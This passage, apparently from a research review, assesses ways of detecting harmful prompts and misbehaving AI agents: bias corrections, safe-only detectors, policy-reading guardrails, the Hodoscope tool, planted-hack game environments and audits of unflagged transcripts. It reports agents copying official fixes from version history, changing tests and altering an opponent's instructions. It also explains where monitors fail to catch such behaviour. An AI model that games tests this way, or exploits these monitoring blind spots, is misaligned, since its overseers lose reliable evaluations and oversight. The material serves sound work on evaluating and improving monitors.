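| Correction | Change in held-out accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Removing shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Adversarial training against source identity | +0.4 |
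| Balancing harmful and benign examples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Weighting datasets by the inverse square root of their size | −0.5 |
| Giving each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Giving each dataset equal weight | −1.0 |
| Projecting out source directions | −1.75 |

Fomin compares these changes in accuracy with his 8.4-point gap in AUROC, which is a different metric. His conclusion that none of the corrections closes the gap still holds, because the gap in accuracy was larger, at 12.5 points on the datasets that contain both classes (this excludes BIPIA, which is almost entirely malicious). He tuned the methods only moderately and doesn't rule out better settings for adversarial training.

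Four of the corrections only change the weight of each training example. Unlike importance weighting, which favours examples that resemble the population where the classifier will run, they use no information about the held-out dataset. Giving a small dataset as much weight as a large one helps only if the small dataset happens to be more like the held-out one.

### Why removing source information can remove safety information

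Adversarial training and projection are both meant to prevent the classifier from detecting the source. In adversarial training, a second classifier is trained to identify the source from the first one's features, and the first is penalised when the second succeeds. For projection, Fomin deleted the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset.

These methods can also remove information about harm. If every dataset in a pool has only one label, the dataset determines the label, so a feature that carries no information about the dataset carries none about the label. For instance, a feature that shows that a prompt is harmful also shows that it isn't from Enron, where every prompt is labelled harmless. Eleven of Fomin's datasets have a single label.

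Projecting out a direction that separates the datasets can also bring harmful and benign prompts closer together. Suppose the two classes differ by 3 units along that direction and by 4 units along another at right angles to it, so they are 5 units apart. Deleting the first direction leaves them only 4 units apart.

Fomin's results fit this explanation. Deleting source directions lowered accuracy by an average of 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions changed it by an average of −0.02 points over ten trials. The effect of deleting source directions varied widely between datasets. Detection rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

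If every source had the same share of harmful examples, a classifier could in principle discard all information about the source without losing anything it needed to recognise harm. RH-Detect, where hacks make up about half of each source, would therefore be a fairer test of these methods. Training on examples from the target data also helps, as OpenAI found when it used unlabelled texts from its own traffic in adversarial training for its moderation system. Fomin's classifiers, by contrast, saw nothing from the held-out dataset.

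### Learning only from safe examples

A developer could also avoid biased collections of misbehaviour by not training on misbehaviour at all. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, describe T3, a detector that learns what safe text looks like and flags whatever differs from it. (Ganguly is not the Ganguli who led Anthropic's red-teaming study.)

T3 starts with about 40,000 safe examples from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, three collections of instructions for language models. Three embedding models turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For each embedding model, T3 takes four measurements of where a new prompt lies relative to the safe examples, such as whether it falls inside the neighbourhood of any of them. A simple statistical model learns which combinations of these 12 measurements are normal for safe text,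 and T3 flags prompts with unusual combinations.

The table shows results for one of the two versions of T3. The last column is the share of safe prompts that this version flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of harmful prompts.

| Harmful examples from | AUROC | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (tweets) | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| Davidson (tweets) | 0.991 | 3.5% |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17.3% |
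| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6% |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% |

Ganguly and colleagues compare the first two false alarm rates with 75.2% and 61.7% for the guardrail DuoGuard, which they treat as the best existing system. But in their own results, Perspective has rates of 51.7% and 10.7% on the same tests. T3 still does better than Perspective, but its advantage on Davidson is much smaller than they claim.

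The bigger problem is that the tests take their harmful examples from each benchmark but their safe ones from the same three collections as T3's training data. An example's source therefore reveals its label. A detector that flagged every tweet would score very well on OffensEval, because the test has no harmless tweets. T3 does much worse on most of the sets in which harmful requests look like ordinary instructions, as one would expect if it partly detects an unfamiliar source.

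T3's results in other languages have the same weakness. Using only English safe examples, it reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on toxic text in 14 languages. If the safe test prompts were also in English, as the paper's general procedure implies, a detector that flagged all non-English text would have done well in the 13 languages other than English.

T3 uses no harmful training examples, so it avoids bias in their selection, but it depends heavily on which safe examples are selected. A legitimate request unlike anything in its three collections can raise a false alarm, while a harmful request phrased like a routine instruction can pass. On OR-Bench, which tests whether guardrails reject harmless prompts that look harmful, T3's false alarm rate was 22% to 25%, compared with 15% for Llama Guard 3 1B. An operator could add safe examples from its own traffic, but would first have to verify that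 they were safe.

### Classifying from a written policy

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard evaluates two open models that receive a written policy and a text, then reason about whether the text breaks the policy. An operator can add a new rule by writing it down instead of collecting examples of violations. This could be especially useful for conduct with few examples, such as collusion between AI systems.

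In OpenAI's internal test, each model had to apply several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right on every policy. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b, the general model it was built from. On ToxicChat, the safeguard model's F1 was 79.3% and gpt-oss-120b's was 76.7%. OpenAI's specialised training therefore helped, although the gain on ToxicChat was small.

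OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still do better, and that they may be worth the effort for complex risks. A policy can't cover every borderline case, but a classifier can learn from examples how people have decided such cases.

Reasoning about every text is slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its internal policy-reading model examines. This brings selection bias back, because if the smaller classifiers miss an unfamiliar kind of harm, the policy-reading model never examines it.

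A model given a policy also won't necessarily use it. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, gave guardrails a financial services policy unlike those in their training. Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 of 0.65, while the general Llama model of the same size had 0.81. ShieldGemma 9B and Granite Guardian 8B also did worse than the general models they came from, although Llama Guard 3 1B did slightly better than its counterpart. Most of these guardrails had apparently partly memorised the usual policies.

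As a remedy, Liu and colleagues vary the policy during training. They randomly delete some of its categories, or have Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite it to prohibit a prompt it previously allowed. The same prompt then appears with both labels, and only the policy text explains the difference. Pairing a hack with an honest answer to the same task follows the same principle.

| Training | Llama 3.2 1B, F1 on finance | Gemma 2 2B, F1 on finance |
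|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuning with varied policies | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Training on varied policies worked better than ordinary fine-tuning for both models, but left Gemma no better than it was before fine-tuning. Simply duplicating the training data to match the larger number of examples did not help Llama. On Do-Not-Answer, a partly unfamiliar set, Gemma caught 74% of the unsafe prompts before fine-tuning, 64% after ordinary fine-tuning and 57% after training on varied policies.

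T3 and the policy-based models are still scored on selected benchmarks. ToxicChat, for example, contains two weeks of traffic from a demo, and it is no more representative when used to test a classifier that was not trained on it.

### Comparing groups of agents

A written policy can't help with misconduct that nobody has thought of. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real software bugs. Some agents looked through the project's version history with the command "git log" and copied the official fix. When asked to judge this action, Claude Opus 4.6 called it routine. It recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit.

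Hodoscope, their tool, looks for behaviour that is more common in one group of transcripts than in others, for example those of one model compared with those of its rivals. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, leaving out details of the particular project. The tool places similar summaries close together on a map, and calculates

difference at a point = density of this group − average density of the other groups.

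A person then inspects actions where the difference is large and decides whether anything is wrong. The tool can also list actions in a suggested order, which favours distinctive regions of the map and avoids repeatedly picking near-identical actions.

Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before finding the first confirmed case.

| Testbed | Groups compared | Misconduct | Hodoscope | Random order |
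|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | Several models | Copying code from version history | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on original and impossible tasks | Changing tests | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | iQuest-Coder and four other models | Copying fixes from version history | 3 | 29 |

The problem in Commit0, which asks agents to rewrite code removed from software libraries, was previously unknown. After its maintainers removed the old history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so the test apparently had 16 tasks, with MiniMax-M2.5 solving five fewer and the others two fewer each. Chance differences between runs could explain some of the smaller losses.

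The search needs no list of misconduct, but it favours misconduct that differs between the chosen groups. If every model cheats equally often in the same way, the difference is zero. Cheating that occurs in only one run may also be too rare to form a visible cluster. In the tests, the target behaviour made up 1.1% of actions on ImpossibleBench, and "git log" made up 2.0% of iQuest's actions. Both are far more common than most serious misconduct is likely to be in deployment. The comparison between groups mattered less in two of the three testbeds. Without it, a version of the tool that favoured dense regions of the map still found the first case at rank 1 on Commit0 and rank 4 on SWE-bench, but needed 62 actions on ImpossibleBench.

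A case found quickly can help a monitor look for more, though it does not show how many there are. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from Hodoscope's ImpossibleBench clusters to the prompts of four monitors. The AUROC of GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.619 to 0.684. That of GPT-5.4-mini, a much better monitor, fell from 0.967 to 0.926, and the share of hacks it caught at a 5% false alarm rate fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made it focus on particular hacks. If so, a few selected examples can bias a monitor even without training.

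### Planting the opportunities

If a developer plants opportunities to misbehave, a program can record every time an agent takes one. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* does this with text games such as Wordle and Battleship. Agents can browse files while they play, and some of the files offer ways to cheat. The table shows how often 12 models used each kind of cheat, as a share of three-game sequences.

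| Planted opportunity | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| File containing the solution | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| Exploitable bug in the game | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| File revealing the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| File that can alter the opponent's instructions | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

These rates have known denominators because the designers know how many chances each agent had. A developer could run a monitor on the same transcripts and calculate its miss rate for each planted hack. However, the paper measures only how often models hack and leaves the use of its environments for detection to future work.

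The drawback is that the designers choose the kinds of hack. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited a bug in 28% of sequences, while GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% and altered them in only 5.7%. A miss rate measured on one kind of hack would therefore poorly predict the miss rate on the mix of hacks in real use. The method also relies on the original environment having no exploitable bugs of its own, which is unrealistic for most large software projects.

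Even an exact count depends on how misconduct is defined. The program records a hack whenever an agent opens the solution file, even if the agent was only exploring, and the game's instructions don't forbid reading other files. The samples are also small. Each model played five sequences in each of the five games with planted bugs, so GPT-5.4's 28% is 7 out of 25, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 49%.

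### Auditing what the classifier did not flag

An operator can estimate a classifier's miss rate on its own traffic by having people check a random sample of the transcripts the classifier did not flag. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of 1,000,000 transcripts, and reviewers confirm 400 of the flags. They then read a random 3,000 of the 999,000 unflagged transcripts and find misbehaviour in three.

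estimated misses = 999,000 × 3/3,000 = 999

estimated detection rate = 400 / (400 + 999) = 29%

Three cases are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged transcripts that are bad runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%, or roughly 206 to 2,919 misses. The detection rate could therefore be between 12% and 66%. Even if reviewers had found no bad transcripts in the sample, they could have concluded only that the classifier detected at least about 29% of bad transcripts, at 95% confidence.

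This sampling is unbiased, but its estimates vary widely when errors are rare, as *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains. Reviewers would ideally read only the bad transcripts the classifier missed. They don't know in advance which those are, but the classifier's scores can help, because a transcript just below the threshold is more likely to be bad than one with a very low score.

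Suppose reviewers therefore divide the unflagged transcripts by score and read 1,000 from the top group and 2,000 from the rest.

| Unflagged group | Transcripts | Read | Bad | Estimated misses | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 20,000 | 1,000 | 45 | 900 | 660–1,200 |
| All others | 979,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0–1,800 |

The estimated detection rate is now 400/1,300, or 31%. Adding up the limits for the two groups gives a range of about 12% to 38%, so the same 3,000 reviews have ruled out the most optimistic estimates. The lower limit hasn't changed, because even a very low rate of misbehaviour among 979,000 transcripts would add many misses. If reviewers read 10,000 transcripts from that group and still found no misbehaviour, the lower limit would rise to about 20%. Sampling by score would help less if the classifier gave most of its misses very low scores, as it might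 with an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

The estimate has to weight each group by its size. Pooling the 3,000 reviews instead and multiplying 45/3,000 by 999,000 would give an estimate of almost 15,000 misses. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) applies such weights to human checks of a model's judgments of AI outputs, because it deliberately oversamples rare categories.

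Similar audits have begun to appear in research on agents. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends reviewing cases near the threshold and cases that a scanner did not flag. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes an audit that aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. The researchers wanted 100 confirmed violations but struggled to find that many, and their estimates of how many violations the scanner caught had wide margins of error. If none of the 25 unflagged transcripts from a benchmark contains a violation, up to 11% of the other unflagged transcripts could still contain one, at 95% confidence. Violations are probably more common in benchmarks than in ordinary use, so an audit of live traffic would usually need to be much larger.

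Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when misbehaviour is rare. If they wrongly flag one benign transcript in a thousand, they will report about three cases in a sample of 3,000 even if the classifier missed nothing. Checking each reported case again takes little time because there are so few. But reviewers won't count misbehaviour they can't recognise, however many transcripts they read.
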